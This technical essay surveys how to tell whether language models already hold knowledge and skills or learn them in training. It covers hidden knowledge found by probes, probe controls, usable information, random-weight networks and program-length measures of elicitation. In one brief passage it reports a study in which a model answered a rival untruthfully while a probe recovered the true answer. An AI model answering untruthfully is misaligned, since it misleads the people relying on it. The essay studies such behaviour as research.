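The usual way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask a question and mark the answer. Gekhman and colleagues object that a single answer depends on the wording of the question and on how the software picks each next word. It also can't show whether a model that answers "NYC" would accept "New York City" too. They therefore define knowledge as a matter of ranking. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and use a scoring function to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that scoring function, is

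K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question. A model with K = 1 has perfect knowledge of the fact.

They tried three "external" scoring functions, which use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts this for the answer's length. The third is the probability that the model labels a proposed answer as correct when shown it with the question. Their "internal" scoring function is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than every external function does, they conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

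One of the paper's examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows some of the scores from Gemma 2, a model with nine billion weights.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of labelling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
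| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. By generation probability, "Volvo" scores above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs. But K depends only on the order of the scores, and the probe gives even its top answer less than a 50% chance of being correct and scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group".

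Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions on Gemma and two similar models, Llama 3 and Mistral. The questions asked whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these questions because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer from a database if it was missing, and had another language model grade every answer.

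The probe ranked answers better than any external function for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external function, equivalent to 0.70 rather than 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external function was always the probability that the model would label an answer as correct, and without it Llama's gap would have looked considerably larger. So the amount of hidden knowledge depends partly on how hard one has tried to elicit it by other means.

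For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For about one in six of these questions (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. There were usually many wrong answers (the counts for the marriage questions work out to over 200 per question), so luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases.

### Whether the probe found the facts or learned them

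The probe can't have learned the tested facts from its training examples, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed any that overlapped with the test. You can't work out who wrote one novel from learning who wrote another, just as one programming demonstration could not have taught the locked models to program.

The probe may have learned a shortcut, though. In its training examples, the correct answers were the model's own first choices, and the wrong ones came from sampling at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. A probe could tell these apart by favouring answers that the model is likely to generate. That shortcut would fail on answers that the model never generated, so it can't explain the 9%. But the correct training answers also matched the database's wording exactly, and the correct answers that the researchers added to the test came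 from the same database, so the probe might have learned to recognise how database entries are written.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli give some reason to take this seriously in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). When models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the activations did. They point out that earlier work had left out this control. Their finding may not carry over to *Inside-Out*, where the probe had to choose between answers to the same question. Testing a scoring function that uses only the text of the question and the answer would show how much of the 40% comes from the model.

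A probe might also pick up something that any model's activations would reveal, such as how obscure a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model. The other model's activations generally worked about as well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would mostly predict the other's. On questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Probes for facts therefore seem to read a small amount of information specific to the model.

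*Inside-Out* also does not establish how the model got the facts. *LUMOS* (2026) argues that studies of what models know rarely check the models' training data. A model that was never trained on text about the Volvo B58 might still rank Volvo Buses above Stellantis, because the question contains the word "Volvo". If its pretraining text did mention the bus, it would be more natural to say the probe had found a memory.

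### The debate over probes

Computational linguists had this argument about grammar some years earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe shows that a network encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. They trained probes to label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

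For comparison, they invented a control task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels in pretraining, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
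|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was hardly better at grammar but much better at memorising, so Hewitt and Liang recommend the linear probe as better evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

In *Probing via Prompting*, tuned prefixes learned almost nothing on a network with random weights but got 74% on random labels with a pretrained one. The pretrained network probably helped, so the random-label control doesn't measure the probe alone.

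Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, go further and call the question a false dichotomy. They take probing to be an attempt to measure mutual information, which is how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here T is the label, R is the network's representation of the sentence (its activations), H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. The network calculates the representation from the sentence, and no calculation can add information about the label. If different sentences always produce different representations, no information is lost either, because the sentence can be recovered from the representation. The representation then holds exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

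Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, because a weaker one only gives a worse estimate. They also accept the awkward consequence that a perfect probe would measure how much a sentence reveals about its grammar, which is a fact about the language rather than the network.

The problem is worse for facts. Whether "Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58" is true depends only on what the sentence means, so a reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power has no uncertainty left after seeing it. By this measure, the activations of any network that preserves its input contain the truth about each sentence it processes, as does a piece of paper with that sentence written on it.

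Pimentel and colleagues had assumed that no two sentences share a representation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds with probability one for the kind of transformer that generates text. For any two different prompts, the distance between the final activations is such a smooth function of the weights that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a vanishingly small set of them. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of landing in the small set, and ordinary training steps don't move them into it.

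They also compared billions of pairs of prompts on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position in one layer by trying each item in the vocabulary until the activations match. The proof has exceptions, such as models whose developers round off the numbers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only for restricted inputs, and not in the strict mathematical sense.

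The theorem also covers untrained networks, so a preserved input is no sign of learning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give this as the reason probing research has concentrated on information that is easy to access. Pimentel and colleagues had already recommended this focus, and their experiments show why. In theory, the representations of BERT, a 2018 language model, must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as a list with one entry per word. Yet in six of eleven languages, their best probes got slightly less from BERT than from such a list, because the probes had too few training examples.

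The two camps disagree less about method than this suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to controlling the representations, as Pimentel and colleagues do, as long as the control is random.

### Information that a particular reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offer a way to define ease of access in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, starting from the example of encrypted messages. In ordinary information theory, an intercepted message reveals the enemy's plans as fully as the decrypted text would, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though it reveals almost nothing to anyone else.

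Their definition therefore names the readers it allows. Let V be a class of permitted readers, where each reader takes an input X and gives a probability to every possible label Y. A reader that gives the true label a probability of p pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits. That is no penalty for certainty and one bit for a probability of one half. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any reader in V can achieve with the input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

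I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V includes every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information.

A small example shows how much depends on V. Suppose X consists of two independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Without the input, no reader can do better than to give each label a probability of one half, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit.

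A linear reader calculates a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and converts it into a probability that Y is 1. A higher score gives a higher probability, and a score of zero gives a probability of one half.

| x₁ | x₂ | Y | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b |

The reader needs high scores in the two middle rows and low scores in the top and bottom rows. But the middle two scores and the other two always have the same total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. Any gain in some rows therefore comes with at least as large a loss in others, because the penalty for a confident mistake is greater than the reward for a confident correct answer. The reader does best with w₁, w₂ and b all set to zero, which makes it answer one half each time. H_V(Y|X) is then 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

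If readers can have a small hidden layer, one of them can calculate h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Then x₁ + x₂ − 2h equals the exclusive-or in all four rows. The reader's penalty can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The two bits are the same in both cases, so whether they contain their exclusive-or depends entirely on the class of reader, and the bits give no reason to prefer one class over the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise says that a network's representation can hold a great deal of information about a label but very little that a linear reader can use.

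Processing can also create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. If a network calculates h in its first layer and passes it on along with the two bits, a linear reader can get the whole bit from that layer. Xu and colleagues see this as a virtue of the definition, because networks are meant to make information easier to use. The definition also makes sense of the idea that a trained model knows things that the text of a question doesn't reveal. The question about the Volvo B58 determines the right answer, but a linear reader could extract little of that information from the words alone. If it can extract much more from Gemma's activations, then Gemma's processing has made some of the information usable.

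Requiring a probe to be linear still only loosely limits what it can learn. The linear probe on ELMo memorised 71% of the random labels, and a linear probe trained on the facts under test could have memorised many of them too. In *Inside-Out*, the restriction on the training examples matters at least as much as the restriction to linear probes. Gekhman and colleagues found that 1,000 training questions worked nearly as well as 2,000, so their result doesn't seem to depend on the exact number in that range.

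### Readers that the model itself uses

One might reply that some ways of decoding a model's activations matter more than others, because information in earlier layers affects the model's behaviour only if later layers can use it. Pimentel and colleagues think that many researchers who prefer simple probes have had this in mind. There is a good case for favouring linear probes, because a transformer chooses its next word by taking weighted sums of its final activations.

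Taken strictly, however, this reply rules out hidden knowledge. A model's later layers turn its activations into its output, so if those layers are the only permitted way to read the activations, the model knows exactly what its output reveals. To call a fact hidden, we have to allow ways of reading the activations that the model doesn't use, such as weighted sums with different weights. How much these may differ from the model's own is again a matter of choice.

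Villuri and colleagues show how much the choice can change the result. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The right answer was yes half the time, but the model answered yes every time. Given a valid conclusion and an invalid one, a linear probe ranked the valid one higher about 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" did so about 89% of the time, even though "yes" always scored higher than "no". Moving the threshold for answering "yes" by a fixed amount raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. In a model with eight billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores fell to less than one percentage point.

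A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. But it may explain some of the results in studies that compare a probe with a model's final answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), for instance, reports that linear probes picked the right option more often than the models did. Part of that difference could come from a bias toward certain options.

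Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses what a probe finds by steering the model's activations along the direction defined by the probe's weights and seeing whether the output changes. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a model answered a rival untruthfully, but a linear probe recovered perfectly which of two possible answers was true. On the trials where one of those answers was true, steering in either direction never produced a truthful reply. The model's later layers therefore did not respond to the information the probe found as one would expect if it controlled the answer.

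*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more of an effect. On 1,024 factual questions, steering a Llama model along directions associated with truth in particular subjects mostly made its answers more truthful, while steering it along a general truth direction made them less truthful. The effects were larger on questions where the model was already more confident. The paper suggests that the intervention strengthens correct knowledge the model already has rather than correcting wrong answers. This is some evidence that models use the information probes read, but it doesn't extend to the surprising cases in *Inside-Out*, where the model fails to state a fact in a thousand attempts.

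Those facts can still be useful to someone who has the probe. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose to 23.7%, from 21.2% for the model's usual answers. When they added the correct answer wherever it was missing from the samples, the probe's accuracy reached 32.0%, but that result depends on somebody other than the model supplying the missing answers.

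Probing measures how accurately a classifier of a chosen type, trained on a chosen set of examples, predicts a given label from the base model's activations.

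## How many bits it takes to make a network do a task

A linear probe on ELMo could memorise most of a set of random labels, and more flexible readout methods can do far more. If any readout method is allowed, even a network with random weights appears to have skills.

### Skills in random weights

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, made image classifiers without changing any weights. They filled a network with random weights and gave each connection a score. Each layer used only its highest-scoring connections, such as the top 30%. Training on labelled images adjusted the scores, and so changed which connections the network used.

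They tried this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a network of 69 million weights. Using 20.6 million of them, the network classified 73.3% of test photographs correctly, the same as an ordinary trained network with about that many weights. In this version, the random weights within a layer differed only in sign. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method to get passable translations from random weights.

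Ramanujan and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this. If a randomly chosen part of the network has a tiny probability q of working well, and the network has S such parts, the chance that none of them works is roughly (1 − q)^S. A network with n connections has 2^n possible selections, so in a large network S is enormous and this chance is close to zero. The argument isn't specific to image recognition, so a large enough random network should contain a part that can do almost anything a smaller network can do.

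Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, also left the connections alone and changed only the input. They made six trained ImageNet classifiers count white squares. They put a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with coloured pixels, which they adjusted by training and kept the same for every picture. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

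All six networks counted squares correctly at least 97% of the time. With other borders, they classified handwritten digits with at least 95% accuracy, even when Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels so that the digits no longer looked like anything. But it would be odd to say that a network trained to recognise sharks and ostriches could count squares all along.

### Counting what the readout can hold

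You can spell out a sentence by crossing out letters in a long random string. If the string uses 26 equally common letters, specifying the distance to the next letter you want takes about six bits on average, while naming that letter takes fewer than five. The crossing-out instructions therefore contain at least as much information as the sentence, and the random string contributes no information about it.

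The same accounting applies to random networks. CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection that Ramanujan and colleagues also used, has 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. Each label holds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so all the labels together hold at most about 166,000 bits, as Blier and Ollivier (2018) calculate in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Choosing whether to keep or drop each of 10 million weights can encode up to 10 million bits, or about 8.8 million if exactly 30% of the weights must stay. The choice of connections could therefore hold all the information in the labels more than fifty times over.

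In this case we know that the choice supplied the information, because the weights came from a random number generator and contained nothing about ships or frogs. Having room for the information wouldn't have been enough to prove this. The network's layout helped, since it was designed for images, but the rest of the skill came from the labelled pictures, so this is new learning, even though it is stored in an unusual place.

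When a readout is trained on a pretrained network, its capacity can be far larger than the amount of information training put into it. Blier and Ollivier point out that storing the weights of one CIFAR-10 classifier in the usual way takes over 428 million bits, about 2,500 times as many as the labels contain. They describe a much shorter way to send the labels to somebody who already has the pictures and the training program. The sender transmits a few labels, and both sides train a network on them. The network predicts the next batch, so the sender transmits only enough to correct its predictions, and both sides train again. This took 45,300 bits in total, and the resulting network was 93.3% accurate.

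A readout with a large capacity therefore doesn't show by itself whether the skill was elicited or learned. A readout too small to hold the skill is much more informative, because the rest of the skill must have come from outside the readout.

By this standard, the coloured borders prove little about what the classifiers knew. The border around a handwritten digit contains about 266,000 adjustable numbers, so even at one bit per number it could store the labels of all 60,000 training digits, which take about 199,000 bits.

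The network still matters, because a border can't classify anything alone. Elsayed and colleagues also tried to reprogram six untrained networks to read digits. Five scored between 10% and 45%, but one reached 93%. They suggest that the random weights may simply have been badly scaled, which would make the borders hard to train. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) examines whether random networks can be reprogrammed, and quotes a 2021 finding that the attempt usually fails.

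### The length of the shortest program

Researchers had already been arguing about the superficial alignment hypothesis, which in its 2023 wording holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Supporters pointed out that 1,000 examples can turn a pretrained model into a good assistant, that fine-tuning can work while changing very few weights, and that a careful prompt alone is sometimes enough. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples.

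Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the hypothesis was too vague for this evidence to settle, and they propose to measure everything in bits. A task T, in their definition, consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over those inputs. They then define three quantities, where δ is the target performance and θ stands for the model's weights:

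C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A task's complexity is the number of bits a program needs to do the task without the model, and its conditional task complexity is the number it needs with the model. The difference is the information the model contains about the task. For example, if solving 90% of school mathematics problems takes a program of 10 million bits without a model and 5,000 bits with one, the model contains 9,995,000 bits of information about doing the task at that level.

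On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is high but C(T_δ | θ) is low. Both conditions are necessary because a short program that uses the model would be no evidence about the model if an equally short program could do the task without it.

The definition also deals with random networks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that

C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant

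where K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that prints out the weights. The reason is that a program without access to the model can always include instructions for making one. Subtracting C(T_δ | θ) from both sides shows that I(T_δ ; θ) can't exceed K(θ) by more than a constant. Computers usually produce random weights with a short program and a starting number, so K(θ) is small however large the network is. A random network therefore contains very little information about any task, even though some selection of its connections would perform it.

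### Turning prompts and examples into programs

To apply the definition, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write Python programs that adapt a model in different ways. Some contain a prompt and place it in front of each question. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers. A third kind contains an adapter, a small set of extra, already trained weights stored at 16 bits each. The length of a program includes its code and the prompt, examples or adapter it contains.

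They compress prompts and examples with the model itself. As with the penalties in the definition of usable information, text to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so examples to which it assigns high probability take few bits.

Measuring in bits puts 1,000 examples, an adapter and a prompt on one scale, which counting examples or trained weights can't do. It doesn't count computing time, so a short program may still train the model for days. It also doesn't count the work of finding the program.

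The experiments used three open models: SmolLM3, with three billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with seven billion and 32 billion. One task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%.

That is 545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, and most of it is ordinary code. If the program used a prompt, the script took 3,704 bits and left 654 for the prompt. If it fine-tuned on examples, the script took 2,832 bits and left 1,526 for the examples. Nobody could explain school mathematics from scratch in 1,526 bits, so the ability to work through the problems must have come almost entirely from the weights.

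A translation task gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits, too small to contain a French dictionary, raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also started from random weights. Their best score on GSM8K was 1.1% with a random Olmo3-7B, compared with 67.6% with the pretrained version. On a test of following simple instructions, such as not using commas, the best scores were 26.6% for the random network and 68.5% for the pretrained one. The random network probably scored 26.6% because meaningless text can satisfy some of the instructions by accident, for example by lacking commas.

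The 1.1% result depends on the training methods as well as the random weights. A program of about 110 billion bits could contain the pretrained Olmo3-7B, ignore the random network, and score 67.6%. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems didn't produce anything like that program, presumably because a network that can't read learns little from them. The result is still a useful control, because the same methods worked much better on the pretrained weights.

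### What later training changed

The models' developers had also post-trained them, meaning they gave the pretrained models further training to turn them into assistants. Before this training, the shortest program that got Olmo3-7B to its best score was about 5 million bits long for GSM8K and about 25 million for the instruction-following test. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores.

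The best scores rose too. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K, and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues think the fall in program length matters more, and see it as a precise version of the idea that post-training brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

The fall is real, but it doesn't favour that idea over the alternative, because the programs would have become shorter in the same way if post-training had taught the models mathematics from scratch. A program doesn't need to contain anything that is already in the weights, whether it got there in pretraining or later. Olmo3's post-training used 45 billion word fragments, about 180 gigabytes of text, which could have taught the models a lot.

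Some of that text was also very close to the test, because the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included the training problems for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the fall, and added two other tasks to help separate the effects.

The small programs that adapted the *pretrained* models are better evidence for the hypothesis, because a program of 4,358 bits can add very little information to a model.

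### Training a handful of numbers

Other researchers have limited the number of weights that training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, measures how much of the performance gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models can be recovered by training only a few parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

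At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold at most 160,000. Choosing at random which parameters to train adds few bits, since a program can reproduce the choice from a random seed. These counts are upper bounds on the bits needed, because a better choice might require fewer parameters. According to the paper, the relationship between the number of trained parameters and performance may be a way to tell elicitation from teaching.

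The smallest update so far comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). They trained 13 numbers to modify Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. Each number controls the strength of a fixed change to the model's weights, so a few numbers can affect the whole network. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

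The result depended on the kind of training. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the 13 numbers to imitate correct solutions, the score reached only 83%. When they trained 120 numbers, the score was 95% with reinforcement learning and 84% with imitation.

They suggest that imitation wastes space because a written solution contains many details, such as its choice of words, that don't affect whether the answer is right, and training has no way to separate these from the details that matter. In reinforcement learning, each grade records only whether an answer was right, so it holds at most one bit. Their training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the grades held at most 90,000 bits. The trained numbers could retain at most 208 of those bits.

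It seems unlikely that 208 bits taught the model to reason, since it already solved three quarters of the problems before training. How much it improved also depends on how one measures the starting point. In a second set of experiments, with harder training problems and a different testing procedure, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised its score to only 91.8%. Some of the 15-point gain in the first set may therefore come from factors such as how the model presents its answer.

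Gains on harder tests are more difficult to dismiss this way. In the second set, training 13 numbers raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen needed fewer trained numbers than Llama, another model family, and that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, training the 13 numbers may partly elicit memorized solutions, which would still be elicitation, but of a less impressive skill.

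### Where to put the limit

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if some program of at most b bits gets it to performance δ. They see no principled way to pick one pair of values for b and δ, so they plot the best score they found at each program length. They don't say how small b has to be for a model to count as already having the skill.

Many cases would depend on the choice of limit. The table lists four GSM8K results for pretrained models and shows whether any of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried would meet each of two possible limits.

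| Model and target score | Shortest program found, in bits | Within 10,000 bits? | Within 10 million bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, 72.2% | 4,358 | yes | yes |
| Olmo3-32B, 78.4% | about 1.2 million | no | yes |
| Olmo3-7B, 67.6% | about 5 million | no | yes |
| SmolLM3, 58.4% | about 50 billion | no | no |

With the same weights, Olmo3-7B would count as already able to score 67.6% if the limit were 10 million bits, but as having had to learn how if the limit were 10,000. The target score matters as much, since raising it from 72.2% to 78.4% makes the shortest known program for Olmo3-32B about 275 times longer.

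*Quantifying Elicitation* reports that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises smoothly, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and recovered performance. A smooth curve has no sudden jump in performance that would give a natural length for the limit. One could put the limit where the curve is steepest, but this would be a convention too.

People with a particular purpose can still choose a sensible limit. A developer worried about careless users might set it at the length of a prompt that someone could type by accident, while one worried about a well-funded laboratory would allow far more. Because they are concerned with different people, the two developers would get different answers about the same model.

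### How far to trust the lengths

No general method can calculate the shortest program for every task, so the published lengths are only upper bounds, and they can be very loose. The program in the last row of the table is about fifty billion bits long, roughly what it takes to store SmolLM3's three billion weights at 16 bits each, so it probably contains a complete retrained copy of the model. But the training problems take up only about 30 million bits in total. A program that contained them and repeated the same training exactly would produce the same weights and be over 1,000 times shorter.

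Upper bounds can show that a model is close to a skill, but not that it is far from one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that if I(T_δ ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, publishing the model's weights doesn't make the task easier. But showing that it is low would require ruling out every short program, which an upper bound can't do.

I(T_δ ; θ) can't be measured because C(T_δ) is unknown. Estimating C(T_δ) would require finding the shortest program that solves school mathematics problems without a pretrained model. That program is probably very long, since understanding the questions requires a good deal of English. Assuming so is reasonable for GSM8K, but the assumption would need checking for a simpler task.

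The lengths also leave out the code in Python's libraries, so somebody could make any program short by putting most of it in a library. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mention this trick and say they avoided it. They also prove that changing the programming language changes every length by no more than a fixed amount. That is reassuring for programs of a billion bits, but less so for one of 4,358 bits, because the fixed amount could easily be larger than the whole program.

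A more basic difficulty is that a short program can still add new knowledge. In the plant example, each label picks one of 20 families and so holds at most log₂ 20, or about 4.32, bits. The 200 labels together hold at most 864 bits, or about 43 per family, which may be enough for a rule such as the one linking square stems to mints. A model that could read descriptions but knew no botany might learn such rules from very little data.

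C(T_δ | θ) would then be low, even though the model had learned its botany from the examples. I(T_δ ; θ) would be high, because a program without the model would have to include the ability to read English. Both values would suggest elicitation, which would be correct for reading but not for botany. The two measures don't separate the knowledge the developers care about from everything else the model contributes. Donoway and colleagues propose a different measure, excess description length, which counts the generalizable information a model absorbs from its training data.

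The bit count works best when the skill is plainly too large to fit in the program, as with Olmo3-32B and school mathematics. The evidence of elicitation is then strong even without an exact value for C(T_δ). When a few sentences could explain the skill, as with the ISBN rule, a small number of bits doesn't show whether the network already had the skill or learned it.

Measuring program length can show whether a known program of at most a stated number of bits reaches a target performance on a task, given a particular model's weights and set of software libraries.

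## Multiplication taught before the test

The 200 labels in the plant example hold up to 864 bits, but a model that already knew its plant families might have needed very few of those bits. After one or two descriptions, it would have worked out that the answer had to be a family name and predicted the remaining labels well. A model that knew no botany would have predicted them poorly for much longer. Donoway and colleagues turn this difference into a measure, excess description length (EDL), which they use to separate elicitation from new learning. They make perhaps the strongest case that the distinction is real, because they also changed what some models knew before the test by teaching them multiplication.

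### Adding up the surprises

Before a model trains on an example, it gives some probability p to the correct label. Its loss on that example is −log₂ p bits, the same penalty as in the definition of usable information. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on the i-th of n examples just before the model first trains on it. The model may then go over the same examples many more times. L_test is its average loss on new examples of the same kind after all training is finished.

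EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

The sum in brackets is the number of bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the inputs, the starting model and the training program, as in Blier and Ollivier's scheme. Subtracting the surprise that remains after training leaves the part of the labels' information that helps the model predict new examples.

Here are two invented runs of five examples, both of which end at a test loss of 0.5 bits.

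| | Losses before training on each example | Sum | Minus 5 × 0.5 | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 bits |
| Second run | 3, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 12 | 2.5 | 9.5 bits |

Both models start at 3 bits and finish at 0.5, so comparing them only before and after training would show no difference. The first model could do the task by the third example. The second was still at 1.5 bits on the fifth, and must have reached 0.5 by going over the examples again. Donoway and colleagues would take a small EDL like the first model's as a sign of elicitation, and a large one like the second's as a sign of new learning.

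EDL should be zero when there is nothing general to learn. If someone assigns each example one of four labels at random, a well-calibrated model uses 2 bits to encode each label, and the trained model still uses 2 bits for each new one. The model may memorise the whole training set, but EDL doesn't count this because it doesn't help with new examples. If memorising makes the model's predictions on new examples worse, EDL can be negative. When Donoway and colleagues shuffled the labels in their experiments, EDL fell to nearly zero, which is good evidence that it doesn't simply measure the amount of training.

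### The two patterns

Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by the number of training examples, n, and compare training sets of different sizes. They report that as n grows, EDL per example falls steadily in elicitation but may rise before falling in new learning.

The rise is easiest to understand from one of their simplified models. A task consists of K equally common items, and the learner has to see one example of an item to know it. An unknown item costs Δ bits more than a known one. With very few examples, the learner is surprised by nearly all of them, but it is also still surprised by nearly everything in the test, so the subtraction takes away most of the sum. As it covers more items, the test loss drops and the gap widens. After it has covered most of them, further examples only repeat what it knows. On average, to a good approximation,

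EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

which peaks when n is about 1.79K.

The plant task fits this model if one description is enough to learn a family. K is then 20, and Δ is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, because a model that has learned none of the families gives each one a probability of one in twenty. A model that had already learned every family, but not what kind of answer to give, would need 4.32 bits for the first description and none after that. A third model might have learned only ten of the families, so that the first description elicits those ten and it has to learn the rest one at a time. The table gives the average EDL per description, in bits, for each of these models.

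| Descriptions in training | Knew all 20 families | Knew 10 | Knew none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.32 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

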